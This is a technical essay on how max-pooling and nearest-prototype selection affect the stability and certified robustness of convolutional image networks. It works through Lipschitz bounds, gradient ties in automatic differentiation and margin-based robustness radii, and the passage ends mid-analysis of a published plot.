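# Max-pooling, nearest-prototype selection and the stability of convolutional networks

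## Background: feature maps, winners and three kinds of sharp change

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns a grid of numbers, usually an image, into an output such as a label ("cat", "lorry"). It works in steps, or layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. These networks were the standard tool for image recognition through the 2010s and remain common, although a newer design, the transformer, has taken over some of their work. Most layers multiply and add, using weights adjusted beforehand by training on labelled examples. A few instead compare several numbers and pick a winner, either the largest value or the smallest distance. Near a tie, a tiny change in the image can change the winner, and Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, attribute part of the instability of vision models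 to such steps. Judging that claim requires knowing what the layers compute and what "unstable" can mean for a function.

### From image to feature maps

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a block of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A convolutional layer has a set of filters (or kernels), each a much smaller block of weights, such as 3 × 3 × 3. Each filter slides across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the input number beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, 2016). *Newton Methods for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Tan and Lin, 2018) writes the same operation as a dot product between the filter and the patch of input beneath it, plus a constant, the bias. With a patch of (1, 0, 2, 1), a filter of (1, −1, 2, 0) and a bias of −3, the result is 1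 + 0 + 4 + 0 − 3 = 2. The results form a feature map, a grid with one number for each position and each filter.

The convolution is followed by a nonlinearity, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

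Feature maps tend to shrink from layer to layer, because a filter k numbers wide fits into a row of i numbers at only i − k + 1 positions. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5 × 5 filters reduce a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, and most of what was at the border is lost. Adding a rim of zeros around the input (padding) prevents this. Often, though, the designer wants a much smaller map, because it takes less computation to process. One way to get it is to use a stride of s, which moves the filter s positions at a time instead of one. A row then yields (i − k)/s + 1 outputs, rounded down, so a filter of width 3 on a row of 5 gives three outputs at stride 1 and two at stride 2. Dumoulin and Visin point out that stride 2 is equivalent to computing every output and then keeping every other one.

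Pooling also shrinks a map, by replacing each small window with a single number, such as the average or, in max-pooling, the largest value. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the 4 × 4 grid with rows (2, 3, 6, 8), (5, 4, 9, 7), (1, 2, 6, 0) and (4, 3, 2, 1) splits into four 2 × 2 windows, whose maxima form a 2 × 2 grid with rows (5, 9) and (4, 6). After several rounds of convolution, ReLU and shrinking, the last layers combine the remaining values into one score per label.

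### Matches and winners

A network can also score how well a patch fits a filter by measuring the distance between them instead of taking a dot product. The filter then serves as a prototype, a stored vector with as many entries as the patch, and a small distance means a good match. *AdderNet* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds networks this way because additions take less computation than multiplications. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) does so for stability, with units that output the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries of the input and the prototype.

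How much does the choice matter? For accuracy, not a great deal. Chen and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ordinary convolution labelled 69.8% of test images correctly, squared Euclidean distance 69.6%, and the sum of absolute differences 66.8%. The first two figures lie so close together for a reason that a line of algebra makes plain. For a patch x and a filter w,

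−‖x − w‖² = 2 x·w − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖².

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every filter compared with the patch, so if all filters have equal length, the nearest filter is also the one with the largest dot product. If their lengths differ, the two rules can select different filters. For the patch (1, 1) and the filters (1, 1) and (3, 3), the distances are 0 and 2.83, so (1, 1) is nearer, but the dot products are 2 and 6, so (3, 3) has the larger dot product.

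An ordinary convolutional layer passes on the responses of all its filters without choosing among them. Only designs with an added selection step choose among filter vectors, for example by replacing each patch's features with the nearest stored vector. Max-pooling, however, selects the largest value in every window, and any network that outputs a single label must select the highest score at the end.

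The winner is an entry, a filter vector or a label, not a value. For the list (2, 7, 5), the maximum is 7, while the argmax, the position of the maximum, is the second entry. A flip is a change of winner caused by a change of input.

### Measuring a change

Whether a change to an input counts as tiny depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into one size. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute change, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The change (3, −4, 0) has an ℓ∞ size of 4, an ℓ1 size of 7 and an ℓ2 size of 5. These sizes can differ much more when the list is longer. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image shifts by 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ size is 0.03, the ℓ2 size is 1.74 and the ℓ1 size is 96.

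A function is continuous at a point if one can keep the output change below any chosen positive size by making the input change small enough. Continuity does not specify how small the input change must be, but the Lipschitz constant gives a sufficient size. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, in stated norms. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write the condition as ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v; the constant is the smallest K that works. For ReLU it is 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) proves the same for whole feature maps in all three norms.

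When one layer feeds another, their constants multiply. If the first can stretch a change at most threefold and the second at most fourfold, together they can stretch it at most twelvefold. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed Euclidean bounds for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000.

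That number is an upper bound, and probably a very loose one, because a change would have to line up with the most sensitive direction of every layer in turn to reach it. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports measurements on AlexNet. The steepest local slope at any of 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44. Ratios between pairs of sample images reached only 0.0073, about 200 times less. Such figures depend on how the images and outputs are scaled, so I would not compare 1.44 directly with 793,000.

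The 200-fold gap within one set of measurements is more informative because it shows that a network can respond mildly to the difference between two photographs but sharply to a small change in a particular direction.

### Jump, kink and steep slope

Three functions of a single number x show the kinds of sharp change that matter here, and a fourth is useful for comparison.

| Function | Output at x = −0.001 | Output at x = 0.001 | Lipschitz constant |
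|---|---|---|---|
| Jump: 0 below zero, 1 from zero on | 0 | 1 | none |
| Kink: max(0, x) | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Steep slope: 1,000x | −1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Tiny jump: 0 below zero, 0.001 from zero on | 0 | 0.001 | none |

When the two inputs are closer together, a millionth on either side of zero, the first function's output still changes by 1. The change stays the same however close the inputs get on either side of zero, so a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. The kink's output changes by only a millionth, although its slope switches abruptly from 0 to 1, which is a nuisance for methods that need smooth derivatives. The steep function's output changes by 0.002. For both the kink and the steep function, the change in output shrinks towards zero as the inputs get closer.

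The function 1,000x is continuous and the tiny jump is not, but in practice 1,000x can be the less stable of the two. An input change of size d changes 1,000x by 1,000d and the tiny jump by at most 0.001, so 1,000x changes more whenever d is larger than one millionth. Image files usually store brightness in 256 steps, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. A change of that size moves 1,000x by 3.9, nearly 4,000 times the most it can move the tiny jump. The surrounding layers also matter, because passing the tiny jump's output through 1,000x produces a jump of 1.

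Turnbull and Čevora make a related distinction between formal instability, where inputs arbitrarily close together receive different labels, and computational instability, where only changes above some minimum resolution count. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Szegedy and colleagues described the mappings that deep networks learn as "fairly discontinuous", but in their own analysis every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the changes they found before the final choice of label were steep but continuous.

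### Attacks, defences and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change that an attacker picks to alter a network's output. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise some sixteen times as strong still left about half the digits correctly labelled. This network used smooth sigmoid units, with no ReLU and no pooling, so before the final choice of label, its sensitivity to the pixels could come only from slope.

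Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the perturbations tried, so a better attack can only lower it. Adversarial training aims to raise it by generating perturbed images during training and teaching the network their correct labels. Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained networks in *VanillaBench*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust of them correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

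A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label. Such a proof can use a Lipschitz constant L, which means that a perturbation of size d moves each label's score by at most L times d. If the highest score leads the runner-up by m, then no perturbation smaller than m/(2L) can change the label. Zhang and colleagues designed distance-based networks to have L = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and in 2021 they certified 35.42% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes of up to 8/255. This is less than half of the robust accuracy that Bunzel lists for the same limit.

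The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes the criticism that keeping the constant low may limit too much what a network can do. Figures in *LipNeXt* (2026) also suggest this. An earlier method, AOL, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255 but correctly labels only 71.6% of unaltered images.

None of these measures separates the effect of a selection step from the effects of the layers around it. To separate them, one has to follow a single flip, in which a different entry becomes the winner. Suppose two entries have values (5.00, 4.99), and a small change in the image turns them into (4.99, 5.00). The maximum stays at 5.00, but the argmax moves from the first entry to the second. A layer that keeps the winner and sets the loser to zero goes from (5.00, 0) to (0, 5.00), so each entry of its output changes by 5 when its input changes by only 0.01. For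 each selection step, one therefore has to determine what reaches the next layer when the winner flips.

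## Max-pooling: a continuous value from a winner that can flip

Max-pooling passes the largest value in each window to the next layer but not its position, so a flip can affect that layer only through the value. The old and new winners are equal when the flip occurs, so the value has a kink there but no jump. How fast the value can change depends on the norm and on whether the windows overlap.

### How far the maximum can move

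Let M be the largest value in a window, and suppose that no entry changes by more than d. The old winner is still at least M − d, so the new maximum is too. Every entry started at or below M and rose by at most d, so none ends above M + d. The maximum has therefore moved by at most d, even if a different entry is now the largest. Since this is true of every window, a max-pooling layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

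The Euclidean norm adds up squared changes across the whole map, so it matters how many windows contain the same entry. Call the largest such number n. In each window, the squared change of the output is at most the largest squared change of an entry, which is at most the sum of the squared changes in that window. Adding up the windows counts each entry at most n times:

(output change)², summed over windows ≤ n × (entry change)², summed over entries.

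Taking square roots gives a Lipschitz constant of at most √n. For windows that do not overlap, such as 2 × 2 windows with stride 2, n is 1 and the constant is also 1. In *Maximal function pooling with applications*, Czaja, Li and colleagues (2021) prove the same bound for a related operation that returns the largest of several averages within each window. Their proof also does not depend on whether the winner has changed.

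Overlap raises the constant because one entry can be the maximum of several windows. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) gives the example of a row (1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1) with windows of width 3 and stride 2. The windows are (1, 1, 4), (4, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and their maxima are 4, 4 and 3. Raising the 4 to 4.1 raises two outputs by 0.1 each, so the output changes by about 0.14 in Euclidean norm.

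On a two-dimensional map, 3 × 3 windows with stride 2 cover rows 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on, and the same columns. The entry in row 3, column 3 lies in four windows. If it is the largest entry in all four, raising it by 0.1 changes four outputs by 0.1 each, a Euclidean change of 0.2. The bound of √4 = 2 is therefore exact. In general, for windows of width k and stride s, the constant is k/s rounded up to a whole number. Avant and Morgansen remark that the effect of overlap is sometimes overlooked in the literature.

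In the ℓ1 norm, the constant is n. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* gives n as an upper bound, and the same one-entry change attains it.

| Windows | Most windows sharing an entry | ℓ1 constant | ℓ2 constant | ℓ∞ constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 × 3, stride 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

### Pooling in bounds for whole networks

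Any certificate that multiplies the layers' bounds includes these constants. *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector designed to have a low Lipschitz constant, keeps one max-pooling layer with 3 × 3 windows and stride 1, which contributes a factor of 3 to its Lipschitz bound. For a given lead of the winning score, that factor divides the guaranteed radius by 3.

A careless derivation can inflate the Lipschitz bound as much as overlapping windows do. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives its bound by writing the maximum of a long list as repeated maxima of two numbers. For a single window of four entries, its formula gives a bound of 2.83 in the Euclidean norm, although the true constant is 1. The excess disappears in the ℓ1 norm, which is why the paper favors that norm.

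Even so, pooling contributes little to the very large bounds obtained by multiplying the bounds for each layer of a network. AlexNet's three max-pooling layers, with 3 × 3 windows and stride 2, together contribute a factor of at most 8, while the weighted layers contribute about 793,000.

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) shows how much such products can overstate the Lipschitz constant. The method divides the input space into regions in which no winner changes and no ReLU switches on or off. The network is linear within each region, so its steepest slope there is easy to compute, and the largest of these slopes is the exact Lipschitz constant. A quickly computed upper bound rules out many regions without a separate slope calculation.

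One test network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, sorted pairs of numbers into the larger and the smaller. Multiplying the layers' constants gave 10.41, while the network's exact constant was 4.49 and took six minutes to find. The method can handle max-pooling, but Splittgerber tested it only on small networks without pooling or convolution, and expects it to fail on all but the smallest convolutional networks unless someone exploits their structure. Luo and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays fast on every large network.

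An improvement that takes less computation is to bound the slope only near a given image. Avant and Morgansen did this for a small digit classifier, using the exact constant for each max-pooling layer. For one test image, they could guarantee that the label would not change within a distance of 0.052, up from 0.00051. The gain came mainly from bounding the ReLU units more tightly, since many of them stay off under small changes to the image.

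### One flip in a window of four

In the window (0.80, 0.79, 0.20, 0.10), the first entry wins by 0.01. Adding 0.02 to the second entry makes it 0.81 and flips the winner, but the output moves only from 0.80 to 0.81 because the first half of the increase closes the gap.

The gradient behaves differently. For each entry in the window, it gives how much the output rises per unit of rise in that entry. The table shows the window as its second entry grows.

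| Second entry | Pooled value | Winner's position | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7900 | 0.8000 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 0.7999 | 0.8000 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 0.8001 | 0.8001 | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 0.8100 | 0.8100 | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

Between the two middle rows, the input changes by 0.0002 and the pooled value by 0.0001. The position and the gradient change completely, and would however close the two inputs were. A kink in a function always appears as a jump in its gradient. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) also classes max-pooling as continuous, unlike layers that set the losers to zero.

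The winner can flip even if each entry changes by less than the 0.01 by which the first entry leads. If the first entry falls by 0.005 while the second rises by 0.005, both reach 0.795, and any further change in the same direction flips the winner. In general, when no entry changes by more than d, the gap between the winner and another entry shrinks by at most 2d. The winner therefore cannot flip if d is less than half the margin, but it can if d is greater.

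An attacker, however, changes pixels and cannot set the entries of a feature map individually. Neighbouring entries come from overlapping patches, so they partly move together. Suppose a filter (1, 2, 1) slides along four pixels a, b, c, d. Its two responses are a + 2b + c and b + 2c + d, which differ by a + b − c − d. If each pixel changes by at most e, this difference changes by at most 4e. For a margin of 0.01, pixel changes of just over 0.0025 are enough to flip the winner, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. If the two patches shared no pixels, changes half as large would be enough. The winner of a near-tie in an early layer can therefore flip under changes that nobody would see.

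During training, the jump in the gradient changes which part of the image the network learns from. The entries of a window are responses of the same filter to different patches, so the gradient of the pooled value with respect to the filter's weights is the winning patch. After a flip, the correction to the filter comes from a different patch. If the two patches look alike, as neighbouring patches often do, the correction hardly changes.

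An attacker can rely on the gradient only up to the point where it jumps. In the original window, lowering the first entry by 0.05 lowers the output only to 0.79, where the second entry takes over, and not by the full 0.05 that the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) predicts. Lowering the output to 0.75 requires lowering both entries, whereas raising it to 0.85 requires raising only one. An attack that takes a single large step can miss the change of winner, but one that recomputes the gradient after each small step will find it.

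### Networks that pass the position on

Some networks do use the winner's position. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, typically has an encoder that shrinks the feature maps and a decoder that enlarges them. Some decoders, such as SegNet's, restore detail by unpooling. The encoder records the position of each maximum, and the decoder puts the value back there and fills the rest of the window with zeros.

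In unpooling, a flip of the winner makes the output jump. If the second entry of the example window is 0.7999, unpooling gives (0.80, 0, 0, 0). If it is 0.8001, unpooling gives (0, 0.8001, 0, 0). An input change of 0.0002 therefore changes the output by 1.13 in Euclidean distance. However close two inputs on opposite sides of the tie are, their outputs differ by at least √2 times the tied value. A decoder that copied the pooled value into all four places would change each of them by only 0.0001.

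The size of the jump depends on the tied value. If both entries are zero, as they often are after ReLU, unpooling gives the same window of zeros whichever one wins. If they are large, a strong response moves to a neighbouring position when the winner flips. The decoder's later layers determine whether that shifts an outline by a pixel or has a wider effect.

Recorded positions also help explain what a network has responded to. Zeiler and Fergus called them "switches" and used them to trace a strong response in a deep layer back to the pixels that caused it. Here a jump in the recorded position affects only the explanatory picture, because the network computes its label without the switches. Two almost identical photographs can therefore receive almost identical scores but produce visibly different pictures.

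Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer from the output backwards, likewise sends the whole signal at a max-pooling layer to the winner's position and zero to the others. Heat maps of the gradient for each pixel therefore have the same kind of jump.

### Exact ties

When two entries tie for the maximum, the pooled value is still well defined, but no single gradient describes how it changes with the inputs. In the window (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), raising the first entry raises the output by the same amount, while lowering it leaves the output at 0.8.

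Exact ties are common in images. A filter that slides over a blank background gives the same response at every position, and ReLU creates more ties by turning all negative responses into zero. Low numerical precision adds others. The usual 16-bit number format has only 1,024 values between 0.5 and 1, so 0.8000 and 0.7999, which are distinct in 32 bits, both round to 0.7998.

Training software has to return some gradient even at a tie. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, compares two rules for max-pooling. The native rule, which the usual libraries apply, assigns the whole gradient to the first tied entry. The minimal rule divides it equally among the tied entries. For the window above, the native rule returns (1, 0, 0, 0) and the minimal rule returns (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

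Even functions within the same library can treat ties differently. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.amax* shares the gradient equally among tied entries, whereas *max*, applied along one axis, sends it to a single entry. Després (2024) tested PyTorch's one-dimensional max-pooling in *A functional framework for nonsmooth autodiff with maxpooling functions* and found that it picks the first tied entry.

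Boustany shows the consequences with a function whose slope should be zero everywhere. It computes the maximum of (t, 2t, 3t, 4t) twice, once with each rule, and subtracts the results. The difference is zero for every t, but the software reports a slope of −1.5 at t = 0. Després explains that all four entries are tied at zero there. The native rule returns the slope of the first entry, which is 1, and the minimal rule returns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is 2.5.

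### What the software computes at a tie

The Clarke subdifferential is a standard substitute for the gradient at a kink. It contains the limits of the gradients at kink-free points approaching the kink, and all weighted averages of those limits. For the window (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), it consists of all lists (w, 1 − w, 0, 0) with w between 0 and 1, so both rules return a member of it.

That can fail once several functions are combined. Boustany gives the example 2·ReLU(x) − ⅓·ReLU(−x), which has slope ⅓ to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right. Its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval from ⅓ to 2. Software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 returns a derivative of 0 for this function, which is outside that interval. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, therefore rejects the common answer that libraries return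 an element of the Clarke subdifferential.

They return a member of a larger set, called a conservative field. Its members may be wrong at individual points, but they give the correct change in the function along almost every curve. The survey notes that this property is enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, converges almost surely.

Després uses a different framework to handle the function max(x, x), where every input produces a tie. The function equals x, so its slope is 1. A rule gives this slope whenever its weights for the two entries add up to 1, as they do under both the native and the minimal rule. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) has since connected this kind of piecewise gradient with conservative fields and derived convergence guarantees for training with it.

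*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) proved that, for a class of networks with bias parameters but without max-pooling, the software always returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential if it uses consistent rules at the kinks. Park, Chun and Lee (2024) showed in *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?* that max-pooling can break such a guarantee. They also derived a condition under which the result is still correct and checked it during the training of common networks. Training often hit points with a kink, but the software almost always returned an element of the Clarke subdifferential there.

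### How much the rule matters in training

A tie between two entries makes the gradient for the filter ambiguous only if the tied patches differ. Suppose the filter is (1, 1) and the tied patches are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a response of 1. The native rule returns the gradient (1, 0) for the filter's weights, and the minimal rule returns (0.5, 0.5). If both patches are (1, 0), however, both rules return (1, 0), because either winner gives the same gradient.

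Boustany's bifurcation zone is the set of weights at which different rules give different gradients even in exact arithmetic. In the compensation zone, ties occur but all rules give the same gradient, apart from rounding errors. A blank background produces these harmless ties because its patches are identical. In exact arithmetic, the bifurcation zone has zero volume in the space of all weights, so randomly chosen weights would almost never fall in it.

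Boustany drew 1,000 random sets of weights for LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, and computed gradients in 32-bit arithmetic for batches of 128 MNIST images. Two runs with the same rule gave identical gradients, while the native and minimal rules always gave different ones. Of these variations, 98.78% were minor, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about the size of a rounding error. The other 1.22% were major, with a peak near 10⁻³. Most of an MNIST image is blank, so one would expect a large majority of ties to be harmless.

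The second experiment used VGG11, a deeper network, and photographs from CIFAR-10. Boustany counted the batches on which the two rules differed by more than a threshold.

| Precision | Batches affected | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 10⁻¹ |
| 32 bits | 46.67% | 10⁻⁸ |
| 64 bits | 0% | 10⁻¹⁴ |

At 32 and 64 bits, Boustany set the thresholds for these percentages at the largest difference that repeated runs of the same program produced on a graphics processor, where the order of additions can vary. The choice of rule therefore had more effect than hardware noise in nearly half the batches (46.67%), although 10⁻⁸ is still a very small number. At 16 bits, the threshold was the smallest non-zero difference between two rules for the slope of ReLU at zero. A difference of 0.1 is less serious than it sounds, because it is a sum over all the weights of the network, and VGG11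 has millions.

In theory, rounding could do far more damage. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) proves that one can construct networks that, when run in floating-point arithmetic, produce given output values but have computed gradients unrelated to those values. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such networks.

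Boustany tested the practical effect by training networks with a family of rules. Each rule adds (1 − β) times the native gradient to β times the minimal one, so β = 0 gives the native rule and β = 1 the minimal rule. Values of β above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two. At β = 10,000, a tie among four entries gives the first a slope of −7,499 and each of the others a slope of 2,500. These slopes still sum to 1, but no one would choose them for ordinary training.

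With β at 0, 1, 10 or 100, VGG11 trained stably on CIFAR-10 and reached similar test accuracy. In 16-bit arithmetic, training broke down for values above 1,000 because the gradients grew without limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, training could become unstable at 10,000, though batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values for each batch, prevented this. A 50-layer network on ImageNet, trained with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, became erratic at 1,000. For realistic rules, Boustany found no effect on training loss or test accuracy, but still recommends the minimal rule because it gives the smallest gradient and so carries the least risk of instability.

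## Choosing the nearest filter vector: where the winner changes and how far away that is

Max-pooling compares the entries of a feature map with one another, while nearest-prototype selection compares a single patch with several stored vectors and picks the nearest. The stored vectors stay fixed after training, so we can work out in advance which patches are assigned to each vector and how far a given patch is from being assigned to a different one.

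### Cells and borders

A patch with only two entries is a point in the plane. If the prototypes are (0, 0) and (4, 3), each prototype's cell consists of the points nearer to it than to the other, and the border consists of the points equally far from both. With Euclidean distance, the border is the line 4x + 3y = 12.5, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the prototypes.

The same holds with more entries and more prototypes. The points at equal Euclidean distance from two given points form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it (*Notes on Convex Sets, Polytopes, Polyhedra, Combinatorial Topology, Voronoi Diagrams*, 2008). Each prototype's cell is the region on its own side of the hyperplanes between it and the other prototypes. This region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A hundred prototypes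 therefore divide the space into at most a hundred pieces, each connected and flat-sided.

At the point (2, 1.49), the nearest prototype is (0, 0), at a distance of 2.494. At (2, 1.51), it is (4, 3), also at a distance of 2.494. At (2, 1.5), on the border, both prototypes are 2.5 away. The smallest distance changes continuously as the point crosses the border, but the nearest prototype switches abruptly.

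For any norm and any number of prototypes, moving a patch by d changes its distance from each prototype by at most d, so the smallest distance changes by at most d. A layer that outputs the smallest distance therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm, with kinks at the borders where the nearest prototype changes. A layer that outputs the nearest prototype's index jumps at these borders. If the layer outputs the prototype itself, as in networks with a codebook, the jump is as large as the distance between the two prototypes, which is 5 in the example.

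### How far a patch is from a border

Let w_i be the prototype nearest to the patch x, and w_j a rival. Expanding the two squared Euclidean distances makes ‖x‖² cancel:

‖x − w_j‖² − ‖x − w_i‖² = 2 x·(w_i − w_j) + ‖w_j‖² − ‖w_i‖².

The left side is the winner's lead in squared distance, and the border lies where it reaches zero. The right side is linear in x, so the lead shrinks at a constant rate as x moves in a straight line. It shrinks fastest in the direction from w_i towards w_j, by 2‖w_i − w_j‖ for each unit moved. Dividing the lead by this rate gives the distance to the border:

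(‖x − w_j‖² − ‖x − w_i‖²) / (2‖w_i − w_j‖).

The patch (1, 1) has squared distances 2 and 13 to the prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 3), which are 5 apart. The patch is therefore (13 − 2)/(2 × 5) = 1.1 away from the border where the nearest prototype changes.

If the attacker's limit is in another norm, Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, measure the prototypes' separation in the denominator with the dual of that norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other. In the example, the separation (4, 3) has an ℓ1 size of 7, so an ℓ∞ change of 11/14, or about 0.79, added to both entries takes the patch to the border. Under an ℓ1 limit, the smallest change that reaches the border is 11/8, or about 1.38, made entirely to the first entry.

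With several rivals, the distance to the nearest flip is the smallest of these values, which does not always come from the runner-up. Suppose the patch is the single number 0 and the prototypes are 1, 1.1 and −1.2. The winner is 1 and the runner-up is 1.1, and the border between them lies at 1.05. The border between 1 and −1.2, the third-nearest prototype, lies at −0.1, so decreasing the patch by slightly more than 0.1 makes −1.2 win.

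When the input consists of pixels, the nearest border point may not be a possible image. Voráček and Hein show that accounting for the limits on brightness, which stays between 0 and 1, can guarantee a larger radius. For the patch (1, 0.4) and the prototypes (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 1), the border is 0.28 away, but the nearest point on it is (1.2, 0.6), where the first pixel exceeds the maximum brightness. The nearest permitted point on the border is (1, 0.8), which is 0.40 away.

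For dot products, the winner is the filter with the highest score x·w. The lead x·w_i − x·w_j is again linear in x, and can shrink by at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ per unit moved. The distance to the border is therefore

(x·w_i − x·w_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

If the filters have equal lengths, this equals the distance for nearest-prototype selection, because ‖w_i‖² and ‖w_j‖² cancel. If each filter has a bias, the lead also includes the difference between the biases.

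Without biases, every border passes through the origin. Halving all the entries of a patch then leaves the winner unchanged but halves the distance to the nearest border, so a smaller change can switch the winner for a faint patch than for a strong one with the same pattern. When the winner is chosen by distance, each cell surrounds its prototype instead of fanning out from the origin. Chen and colleagues' plots of trained networks show a similar contrast. The features of an ordinary convolutional network separated the classes by angle, while those of AdderNet clustered around class centres.

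### Half the margin is always safe

The border formulas above depend on Euclidean distance or dot products, but a simpler bound holds for every norm. Let m be the margin, the gap between the smallest and second-smallest distances, and suppose the patch moves by a distance d < m/2. Each distance changes by at most d, so, as in a pooling window, the gap between the winner and any other filter vector shrinks by at most 2d. Since 2d is less than m, the winner stays the same.

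Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved the corresponding bound for labels, where only prototypes with a different label count as rivals. They showed that the bound is tight, since for some inputs a change of exactly this size reaches the border. Their proof covers distances derived from a norm or from a seminorm, which can assign a size of zero to some nonzero changes. Voráček and Hein later showed that the proof needs only the triangle inequality, so the distance does not have to come from either.

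For Euclidean distance, one can see how cautious the bound is. Write d_i and d_j for the distances from the patch to the winner and a rival. The exact distance to their border is

(d_j − d_i)/2 × (d_i + d_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖.

The first factor is half the gap. The second is at least 1, by the triangle inequality, and equals 1 only if the patch lies on the segment between the two prototypes. For a patch far from both, the second factor can be much larger. The patch (0.5, 10) is 10.01 from the prototype (1, 0) and 10.11 from (−1, 0), so half the gap is 0.05, but the border is 0.5 away.

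With other distances, an exact answer can be hard to compute. Voráček and Hein showed that when the winner is the prototype nearest in ℓ1 distance, finding the smallest change that flips the winner between just two prototypes is NP-hard if the change is measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. A fast algorithm exists if the change is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Computing half the margin takes one subtraction and one division in every case.

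The winner also stays the same if each prototype moves by less than m/2, because the winner's distance then grows by less than m/2 and each rival's shrinks by less than m/2. Saralajew and colleagues call this radius the hypothesis margin. A small training step, or storing the filters at a lower precision, therefore cannot change the winner for a patch with a large margin.

In a deep network, the patch is the output of earlier layers, so the margin measures distance in their feature space. To get a safe radius in pixels, we have to divide the margin by those layers' Lipschitz constant. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that a constant valid only around the image is enough.

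If there are finitely many prototypes and one is strictly nearest to a patch, the margin is positive, and every patch within half the margin of that patch has the same winner. Arbitrarily small changes to a patch can therefore change the winner only where two or more prototypes tie for the smallest distance.

### Four vectors on the unit square

This appears to contradict a demonstration by Turnbull and Čevora. They coloured each point (x, y) of the unit square according to which of four vectors won there: (1/2, 1/2), (2/3, 1/3), (1/3, 2/3) or (1/4, 3/4). Their plot shows what they call "a true unstable region", in which points with different winners are dense in each other, so every neighbourhood of a point contains a point with another winner. They take this as evidence that even very simple filtering is unstable.

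The paper's text defines the winner as the filter vector with the largest dot product with the point, but the caption defines it as the one with the smallest ℓ1 distance from the point.

The dot product cannot produce the pattern. Each of the four vectors has the form (a, 1 − a), so its score is

ax + (1 − a)y = y + a(x − y).

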